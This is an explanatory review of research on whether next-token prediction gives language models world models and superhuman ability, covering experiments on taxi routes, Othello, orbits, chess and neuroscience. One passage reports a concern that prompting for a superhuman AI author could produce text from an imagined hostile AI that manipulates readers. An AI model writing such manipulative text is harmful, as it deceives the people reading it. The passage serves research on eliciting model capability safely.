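Every Othello game reflects the same rules, but the evidence for a fact about the real world is often scattered across many documents, none of which states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such evidence through training.

They gave Paris a made-up name, such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements of where it lay relative to known cities. They left out known cities within 2,000 kilometers, because including them would have made the task trivial, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match figures it had memorized. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Afterwards they asked which city and country City 50337 was, and what people eat there. The model consistently beat the baseline on these questions, although the prompts included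 none of the distances and the model did not write out any reasoning.

In another task, each training example was a single flip of a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model can lower its loss by 0.082 nats per flip just by raising the probability of "heads" to 70% after that coin's name. But the trained models could also tell when a coin was biased, though no training example included that question. In a third task, GPT-3.5 was trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from 19 mathematical functions. It could then write definitions of many of them and compute inverses, though it failed to learn some.

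GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained models had learned the hidden facts during training and were not recalling individual examples when questioned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

These experiments support the claim that a model can learn a hidden cause behind text through training, but the task was fairly easy. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris in its original training, and it received thousands of consistent clues about one name. Attaching a new name to a familiar city is easier than forming a concept that nobody has written about.

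Text from many authors also contains contradictory clues, but training can do more than average what the authors claim. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data supported the reliable sources.

### Good routes from a bad map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. Suppose the board is 1,000 rows high and a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. The model has no information about the board, but all its predictions are legal unless a column is full. Since each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, the share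 of possible boards with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 99.3\%.$$

Vafa and colleagues also proved that a model has fully recovered the rules if its predictions allow exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence. A perfect predictor therefore needs the right world model, at least in its behavior, though a nearly perfect one may have almost none of it.

The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and one on random walks. All three transformers' top predictions were legal turns almost 100% of the time. The transformer trained on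 shortest routes also found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases.

The researchers then took two different routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns can follow either route, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect model scores 1 on this test, which they call compression. The three transformers scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50.

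The failures had practical effects. When the researchers forced the shortest-route model to take its lowest-ranked legal turn 1% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they did so 10% of the time, it fell to 6%. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors could not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

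In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map after all. They could reliably decode 99.6% of the intersections. When they changed the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, the model usually chose the turn that led from there to the destination. Another part of the network represented the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

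According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When it is still far from its destination late in a long ride, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and other intersections interfere. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This recovered only part of the lost performance, but it shows that a model's bad routes are not proof that its map is bad.

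The results differ for the models trained on efficient routes. In the table, the legal turns and compression scores are from Vafa and colleagues. The other two columns are from Beckmann and colleagues, whose detour test forced a bad turn up to three-quarters of the time.

| Training routes | Legal top prediction | Compression score | Intersections reliably decoded | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
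| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest under varying traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The random-walk model trained on more data, but the extra data probably isn't enough to explain the difference. It trained on 4.7 billion tokens, while a network of the same size trained on 1.7 billion tokens of routes under varying traffic and recovered almost none of the map. The variety of the routes seems to matter more, because efficient routes don't show where wrong turns lead.

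Othello shows a similar pattern. The network trained on random games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. The championship network also had fewer than 1% as many games to learn from, so its worse results may partly reflect having less data. If the same holds for language, a model may learn less about the world from polished expert writing than from text that also records mistakes and their consequences.

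### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn that law.

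Researchers simulated planets around many different suns, turned the positions into tokens and trained a transformer to predict the next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on the planet, using a small number of examples. A network that already represented the force, or the quantities that determine it, should have needed few examples to get the rest right. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems used for testing.

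Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few of the labels and examined how it labeled other boards. A network that relies on a model of the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board. The networks tended instead to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This fits the direct training pressure that *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* describes.

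The orbit result clearly shows good prediction without the deeper theory, but training on this task did little to favor learning that theory. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's geometry would have predicted the positions perfectly, and Newton's law could not have lowered the loss any further. Real observations contain more information about gravity. For example, astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus was straying slightly from the path predicted from the pull of the known bodies.

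*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the network. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with unrelated representations for neighboring bins, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

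To get a Newtonian model, they also had to restrict how far back the network could see. With a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{\|\vec r(t)\|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull, where $GM$ sets its strength. A network that sees a long stretch of the path can fit an ellipse and continue it, but one that sees only the latest positions does not have enough of the path to do this, so it has to learn the pull.

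Liu and colleagues got different theories from the same orbits by changing the network. Their changes are simple and general, but they knew which theory they wanted. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know in advance how much of the past to hide from the network. The researchers also replaced token prediction with a numerical error measure, so their success does not show that ordinary next-token training would find the law.

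### A path that training does not find

A model can also fail because training never reaches the low loss that the right solution would give. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this with a simple puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The model reads a shuffled list of all the connections, then the central point and the end of one path, and has to write out that path.

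Suppose the paths are 7→21→4→88 and 7→35→60→12, and the goal is 12. Both 21 and 35 follow 7, and the first step alone doesn't show which one leads to 12. But each node on the way back from 12 has only one predecessor, so the model could trace the path backward internally, through 60 and 35 to 7, and then write it in the right order.

Next-token training gives the model an easier option. As it learns to predict each number, its input includes the correct earlier numbers. To predict 60, it only has to find the connection that starts at 35, and to predict 12, the one that starts at 60. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

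The cheat works for every number except the first one after the start. To get that number right, the model has to trace the whole path backward, and training no longer rewards it for any of the intermediate steps. As with factoring, a partly correct method doesn't improve the prediction. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve it.

The researchers trained two transformers (one a pretrained GPT-2) and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 of these puzzles. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles with $d$ paths they chose the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, as if guessing. With five paths of four numbers each after the start, a model that guesses the first number and looks up the rest gets 80% of the tokens right but only 20% of the paths. Its average loss is $(\ln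 5)/4\approx0.40$ nats per token, all from the first number.

The networks could represent the solution. Their accuracy rose sharply when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Hiding the correct earlier numbers during training, which made the cheat impossible, also worked on some easier puzzles, but on most puzzles the networks could not even learn the training examples this way.

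Reversing the path is a way of writing out the intermediate steps, as when Abreu and colleagues had their model name the screenwriter before the award. A language model that reasons in writing can trace the path backward before answering. The failure therefore concerns text whose writer planned it but left no record of the planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels are like this, because an author may choose a backstory before inventing the conflict that precedes it on the page, but they did not test this.

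Next-token training does not rule out all planning, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a language model that represents where a line of text is going and uses this to shape the words leading there.

### What a minimized loss guarantees

Another common objection is that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is $1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$. Low loss alone gives little protection against this. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a judge that reads $k$ tokens and has to tell the model's text from real text. If the reducible loss is $\delta$ nats per token, the judge's advantage is at most

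$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\delta}{2}}.$$

An advantage of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. For Chinchilla's estimated 0.16 nats, the bound reaches 1 at about 12 tokens, so it doesn't limit the judge's advantage on longer passages.

Cao and Vempala proved a much stronger result for models whose loss is as low as it can be for their size. If a judge has an advantage of $\alpha$, a slightly larger network could contain both the model and the judge, and make the continuations that the judge flags less likely. This would reduce the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token. So we can rule out such a judge, without knowing what it would look for, if the best slightly larger network does not reduce the loss by that much.

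For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the required reduction is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{4\times100}=0.000025\text{ nats per token}.$$

That is less than 1/6,000 of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Lapses that a simple program could detect may therefore barely affect the average loss.

The full theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. For a chosen window of $k$ tokens and advantage $\epsilon$, training at two neighboring sizes is enough, with a probability of at least 90%, to find a model that no judge within set limits on size $\ell$ and running time can tell from real text. The model's size is at most of the order

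$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^4}(\ell+k),$$

however long the documents are. If a small program can check whether the steps of a derivation are correct, and the training text contains only correct ones, the model will almost always write correct derivations of up to $k$ tokens.

The conditions are demanding:

- Training must find the lowest loss possible for a network of that size. The theorem does not establish that any practical training method does.
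- The loss is the exact average over the distribution of text. Cao and Vempala do not work out how much text a real training run would need.
- The judge sees continuations of real text, so the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar prompts.
- The network may need an enormous amount of computing time. The bound grows exponentially with $k^2$.

The last condition explains how the theorem can hold for text that lists the prime factors of large numbers. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, so a model must produce the right ones to pass. The theorem assumes the model has enough time to find them by brute force, but no real language model does.

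Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle does not contradict the theorem. A small program can check whether a path ends at the goal, and a network with the lowest possible loss would pass that check. Their networks failed because training did not reach that loss.

The theorem also doesn't imply superhuman ability, because it guarantees a close match to the training text, including its mistakes. A model that repeated a common misconception much less often than people do would not match closely, since a judge could tell its output from the training text.

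### Which models carry over to new cases

Sutskever's claim is strongest for a perfect predictor in a world where every situation can occur in the text. Real networks have a low average loss on familiar text, which several different internal models could produce. For example, a network can predict taxi routes with or without an internal map of Manhattan, and it can predict orbits by fitting ellipses or by applying the law of gravity.

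Such models differ in training loss only to the extent that their predictions differ on the training text. Two models that differ only in situations that never occur in that text have the same training loss. In the taxi experiment, the random-walk model did worst late in a ride and far from the destination. Those situations made up 0.1% of the positions in training but 5.4% in Beckmann and colleagues' test, so an error there counted about 54 times as much in the test as in training.

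Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved that under certain conditions, a model that predicts accurately gives similar representations to words that appear in similar contexts. This helps explain why models learn so much about meaning from prediction. But many sets of representations predict equally well, and the network's design helps determine which one training finds. Wang shows that a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly favors some of these sets.

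A world model is therefore most likely to generalize when the training text is varied enough that shortcuts raise the loss. In the example of the new disease, a model that had only learned how doctors usually write would do poorly at predicting case histories from many kinds of patients. A model trained on those histories might still fail to predict the effects of a treatment that no doctor had tried, because several theories of the disease could fit the records equally well.

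Sutskever's imaginary person is a harder case, since nobody with mental ability so far beyond ours has written any text. One model might have learned how knowledge and reasoning lead to good decisions, and could extend this to someone with more of both. Another might have learned how each kind of existing writer sounds, and would probably write in an impressive style without offering better ideas. The two models could have almost the same loss on human text. Sutskever sounded more cautious in November 2025, when he suggested to Patel that models may not generalize well enough, which could help explain why they do better on tests than in real use.

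## Why a model may know more than its text shows

Even a model that understood the world better than any writer would not always use that understanding when it writes. Suppose a child has done four sums on a worksheet and forgotten to carry the 1 in each. The next sum is 47 + 38. The most likely next entry is 75, because the child will probably forget again, so a model that puts most of its probability on the correct answer, 85, has a higher expected loss than one that favors 75. Anyone who saw only the 75 might conclude that the model cannot add, though it might write 85 on another child's worksheet. Lowering the temperature would make the model write 75 even more consistently.

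A model can predict text far better than humans do and still write exactly at the human level. The case against a ceiling is about how well it predicts, while the case for one is largely about what it writes, including its mistakes.

*Simulators*, an essay that a reader quotes under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, similarly argues that the most capable text in a data set does not limit what a model can learn from the whole set, because the texts together reveal how the world works. It adds that getting that knowledge back out may be harder.

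### Predicting what people say and what they see

The wording of a prompt can decide which kind of knowledge a model uses. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no one has noticed. The best continuation of "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is what a person would say, and people answer from their theory of the planets, even where it is wrong. If the prompt is instead "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best continuation is Venus's actual position, because astronomers write down what they see even when they expected something else.

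If someone asked this model directly whether the records contain an unknown pattern, it should answer as a scientist would and say that nobody knows of one. But a user could have it complete the record for one date after another and plot the results. Cunningham thinks this might help people find the pattern.

The list of primes works like the second Venus prompt. The user supplies the product, and arithmetic determines the factors, regardless of whether the author could have worked them out. A user can therefore elicit ability beyond that of the model's sources when facts about the world determine the next token, but not when an author's beliefs do.

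The model also has to treat the text as a reliable record. The correct factors almost always follow a product in a computer-generated list, but wrong ones might follow the same product in a pupil's homework. If the user enters a famous number that nobody has factored, the most likely continuation may be a remark that its factors are unknown, even from a model that could find them.

Dates in the future cause a similar problem. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model never sees text from after its training data ends. Given a future date, it may predict a document written in the present but dated in the future, such as a story. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from news articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but the results were erratic, and it could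 reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. They suggest training on text in the order people wrote it, or labeling every document with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a later date in a format that was reliable during training.

Even then, the earlier text must contain enough information. In the discussion under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, one commenter imagined training a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each with its title and date, and then giving it titles and dates from 2020. Another objected that papers report facts that can't be inferred from earlier papers, such as the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria. A third mentioned Darwin, who inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. The objector accepted that a model could infer some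 things, but doubted that it would produce a real paper from 2020 rather than fiction that someone could have written in 2010. The objection holds for the bacteria if the earlier text contains no evidence of them.

### A chess model that estimates the players' skill

When several kinds of author could have written a text, a good predictor has to estimate which kind did. Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ the next token and $s$ the skill of the author. Then

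$$P(y|x)=\sum_s P(s|x)\,P(y|x,s).$$

The model needs an estimate of the author's skill, $P(s|x)$, and a prediction for each level of skill, $P(y|x,s)$. Suppose strong chess players find the best move in a position 70% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the player being strong, it gives that move a probability of 65%. If it assigns a 99% probability to the player being weak, it gives the move only 20.5%. The model has the same knowledge of chess in both cases, but when sampled at temperature 1 it plays much worse in the second.

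*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found such an estimate and changed it. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from Lichess. Like ChessFormer, the models saw only the moves. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games from this model differed from every game in the training data, so it was not reciting games from memory.

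As in the Othello experiments, a linear probe recovered the board from the larger model's activations, getting 99.6% of squares right. Karvonen then erased a piece from this internal board by subtracting a vector. The share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 41% to 92%, which shows that the model used the representation to choose its moves.

To test whether the model estimates players' skill, Karvonen trained another probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. The estimate is fairly coarse. A probe that predicted the white player's rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The difference is small partly because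 most of the players had similar ratings.

The skill probe worked best in the last layer, and the board probe in an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences which move it selects. If so, the model has good moves available even when it predicts bad ones.

Karvonen tested this by averaging the model's activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak players. The difference between the two averages was a "skill vector". Karvonen added it to the model's activations to raise the model's estimate of the players' skill, and subtracted it to lower the estimate. Each version of the model then played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. Half of the tests started from the normal position and half after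 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

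The unchanged models did badly in games that opened with 20 random moves. Such a game looks like one between very weak players, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves, though the unfamiliar positions may also have hurt the models' play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6, a gain of about 230 rating points by the usual formula. The vector was the same in every position and carried no information about which move was best, so the model must already have been able to find better moves.

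The hidden ability was still below the average of the people in the data. A win rate of 72.3% against an opponent rated 1300 corresponds to a rating of less than 1500, and the average rating in the training games was 1690. Raising the estimate further did not produce a master, since very large additions made the model write illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen's experiment shows that a model can write below its ability. Hidden superhuman ability would require this, but the experiment does not establish that any exists.

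A language model may face the same difficulty with its own mistakes, because when it writes, it bases each prediction partly on its own earlier output. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses this to defend neural network pioneer Yann LeCun's argument that even extremely superhuman next-token prediction does not imply an ability to write long texts. The chess result suggests that such a failure could happen if a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, lowers its estimate of the author's skill, and continues at the lower level.

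### Prompts for work beyond any human's

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for better work. Hubinger and colleagues examine how far this can go by comparing a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt is an observation from this camera, and the model infers what kind of world and author would have produced it.

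They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since nobody who wrote under such a heading at the time would have had one. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, which attributed the text to an alignment research group, the model wrote the opening of a report that said it presented a full solution. We can't tell from this whether the model was now doing its best or only imitating a more confident document. (This version of GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human ratings, so the example says less about base models.)

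Better prompts can make the model predict a more capable author, but only as far as such authors seem likely. If nobody alive could do a task at some level, a model that predicts present-day text will predict that nobody has done it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users could not get superhuman work out of such a model by prompting it this way, even if it had the ability.

A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* thought that a future model might continue the prompt "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:" with a valid proof, even if no human in the training data could have found one. The hypothesis was unproved at the time. The model would write a valid proof if that were the most likely continuation. But the prompt could also precede an error, a joke or a piece of fiction, and if the model gave one of these a higher probability,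 it would apply its ability to writing a convincing but wrong proof.

A user can try to rule out fiction by adding evidence to the prompt, such as the address of a reliable website or reviews by experts. This evidence is also text and can be false, so the user can show the model only that somebody called a proof correct, not that it is correct.

The evidence may also point to an author who isn't human. In 1990, Hubinger and colleagues note, an exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players, whereas in 2022 it would have come from a computer. To put invented numbers on this, suppose computers played 1% of recorded games, and half of their games reach a standard that only one human game in a million reaches. The odds that a game of this standard came from a computer are then

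$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.99\times0.000001}\approx 5{,}000\text{ to }1.$$

Attributing a chess game to a computer helps the user, because the training data contain many computer games and the model can predict similar moves. In 2023, there was no comparable record of superhuman research, so a model that attributed a research paper to a superhuman AI would have had to guess what such an AI would write, using only its own ability. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried that the imagined AI might be hostile and that its text might manipulate the reader. They concluded that prompting, or fine-tuning with the same effect, could safely produce at most what some conceivable group of humans could do.

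This limits safe use but doesn't settle how capable a model is. The limit has also changed since 2023, because recent text includes proofs by AI systems that no person had found. A prompt for an exceptional proof can now lead a model to predict text by such a system.

Asking for more than a model can do brings no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts, each asking for less likely work than the last, and stopping when the results no longer improve. This would find the best the model can do in response to prompts, provided somebody can judge which results are better.

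### Whether other methods could bring the ability out

One speculative hypothesis, posted on LessWrong, is that the simplest way to represent the writing of many different people is a single superhuman model of reasoning and knowledge, plus a memorized list of the limits and biases of each group of writers. If so, a very unusual prompt or a little further training might give access to that superhuman model. The author did not consider the idea particularly likely.

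Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that some modest version of it has to be true. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person has. A single prompt may lead the model to imitate only one kind of writer, but the model still has the rest of its knowledge. Anyone who says this knowledge can never come out has to show that every method of drawing it out fails, including reinforcement learning and automatic prompt tuning. Branwen called this "a truly remarkable universal claim with a heavy burden of proof", because it would mean the model could never use pieces of knowledge together unless some human had all of them.

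A weaker version of the hypothesis, which its proposer found less remarkable, is that no single prompt brings out everything a model knows. Some knowledge might be accessible only if the prompt sounds like it was written by, for example, an American gun rights activist. But most of Branwen's point would still hold, since a program could send many prompts and combine the answers.

Branwen is right that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a ceiling on what can be elicited from a model, because one successful method would refute that claim however many others had failed. The argument is strongest for breadth of knowledge, since we know the model has more of it than any person. It can't show that a model can reason more deeply than any person, so Branwen treated the extent of the hidden ability as something researchers have to measure.

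How much hidden capability further training could bring out depends on how the model represents the many authors of its training text. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn*, which the same author wrote with Joar Skalse, describes five possibilities. They had thought about these for less than an hour and expected all five to be wrong in detail.

| What the model learns | What further training could bring out |
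|---|---|
| A separate model of each writer or group | Slightly different human writers |
| A range of human types, each with its own knowledge and abilities | Little that is superhuman, because each type suppresses some abilities |
| A superhuman core and a list of each group's limits | The core without the limits |
| A reasoner with superhuman knowledge of the world, which works out what each writer knows and believes | Superhuman work, by setting the imagined writer to someone rational who knows everything |
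| A highly capable mind that plays each writer as a character | Much the same as for the reasoner |

Karvonen's result counts against the first possibility, at least in chess, because one vector improved play across many positions. It fits the second and the last three equally well, since adding the vector may only have moved the model from one type of human player to a stronger one. A vector that produced better play than any in the training data would have favored the last three, but Karvonen's models were too weak for that test.

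When developers train a model further by rewarding correct answers, the model is no longer rewarded for repeating common mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates ability or brings out what is already there. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model already contains all the lines of reasoning that the trained model uses. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a four-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from a mathematics competition, where reward training had raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities gave no consistent improvement. But when the base model wrote the text and the team substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the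 time, they recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but often failed to choose the right direction. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why rewards alone may not go much further. If every attempt at a problem fails, all earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Across five models, ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Training on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near the limit of each model's ability, followed by more reward training, raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models. In these experiments, rewards mostly brought out existing ability, and extending it required the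 teacher's solutions. The models were small, however, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer reward training did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

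## Tests of text-trained models against people

Researchers have also compared text-trained models with people, or with what people knew when they wrote the training text. The models are much better than people at predicting the next token and clearly better at telling real research results from altered ones. The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Models trained only on old text can test this cleanly but are still weak, and the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were built with much more than next-token training.

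Cunningham grades a model by comparing it with the average person (weak), the average of people's answers (medium), the best single person (strong) and the best person on each question (super-strong).

### Guessing the next token

The most direct test gives people the model's training task. Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where players guessed the most likely next token at each point in random passages of web text, seeing the real token after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

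Some of this gap comes from the tokens. People don't think in word fragments, and the players had not studied how the models' vocabulary splits words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. The fragments may have handicapped the players, but the filter may also have reduced the models' advantage, because it often removes rare names, whose frequencies models estimate far better than people do.

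Accuracy ignores how confident a guess was, so the team also estimated people's loss using the paired-token method. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less secure than the first because it rests on only 120 different contexts, participants could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

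People's loss also rises when they misjudge how likely they are to be right. Suppose a player picks the right token of a pair 90% of the time. The average loss is 0.33 nats if the player always answers "90%" and 0.47 nats if the player always answers "99%", although the player knows as much about the text in both cases. Shlegeris and colleagues think that poor calibration probably explains part of the high human loss. It can't explain the accuracy result, because confidence did not affect the accuracy scores.

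GPT-Neo-125M beat every player, so it meets the strong grade on this task. The super-strong grade makes little sense here, because if enough people guess different tokens, one of them will nearly always be right. The comparison is old, but later models have much lower losses than GPT-3 and people have presumably not improved, so the evidence is stronger now.

GPT-Neo-125M could not write a coherent essay, though most of the people it beat at next-token prediction could. The test refutes the claim that human-level prediction is a barrier but provides almost no evidence about other abilities.

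### Picking out real results

Predicting the outcome of an experiment is closer to what people want from a capable model. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested models and human experts on this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Their test, BrainBench, pairs each abstract from a set of neuroscience papers published in 2023 with an altered version that has the same background and methods but different results. The expert or model has to pick the original.

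In the BrainBench test, 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models chose which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reported the study's actual results. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and those with the most expertise in the relevant subfield scored 66.2%. The models averaged 81.4%. The researchers computed each model's loss on both versions and counted the version with the lower loss as its choice, instead of having it write an answer.

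BrainBench is unusually good evidence about next-token prediction because the score comes directly from the model's probabilities, and base models did better than the chat-tuned versions of the same models. The models' advantage over the experts therefore did not come from training on ratings or rewards.

The result clearly meets the weak grade, since the models beat the average expert. It doesn't settle whether they meet the medium grade, because a panel can be much more accurate than its members. If experts made independent errors and each was right 63.4% of the time, a majority vote among eleven of them would be right 82% of the time, about the same as the models. Real experts share assumptions and would gain less from voting, but the comparison with individuals doesn't measure how much less.

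Two other confounds are possible. A model might have seen the original abstract, or a preprint of it, during training. The BrainBench team looked for signs of memorization and found none that would explain the scores. The altered versions might also read slightly less naturally than the originals, which a model could detect without knowing any neuroscience. The team found that accuracy fell when models saw only the sentences containing the results, so the models were also using the background and methods.

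Follow-up work by members of the team makes it seem less likely that the models succeeded by reasoning as a scientist would. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters matched the experts after training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text. In another experiment, models trained on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order did about as well as models trained on normal text. A person could hardly learn neuroscience that way. The models seem to have relied on breadth more than depth, picking up regularities across thousands of papers, such as which kinds of treatment tend to affect which measurements.

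BrainBench's use of probabilities instead of answers in words also matters. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese. Its average perplexity was 31 on real historical events, 75 on invented ones, and 133 on real people doing invented things, such as a famous poet demonstrating the art of flying. The complete descriptions of the real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorized them.

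The model's writing, however, did not show this difference. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Classical authors often said politely that they did not know before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned to do the same. A test based on its text would have missed knowledge that its probabilities revealed.

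### Models trained only on old text

Picking a real result from two candidates is much easier than coming up with it. To test for discovery, researchers would like a model trained on everything known before a breakthrough and nothing from after it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that did so would have gone beyond every source in its training data and met the super-strong grade on that question.

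To keep later knowledge out of a test, researchers have to train the model only on text from before the cutoff date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modern model instructed to play someone from the past still draws on later knowledge, especially where the link to later events is indirect.

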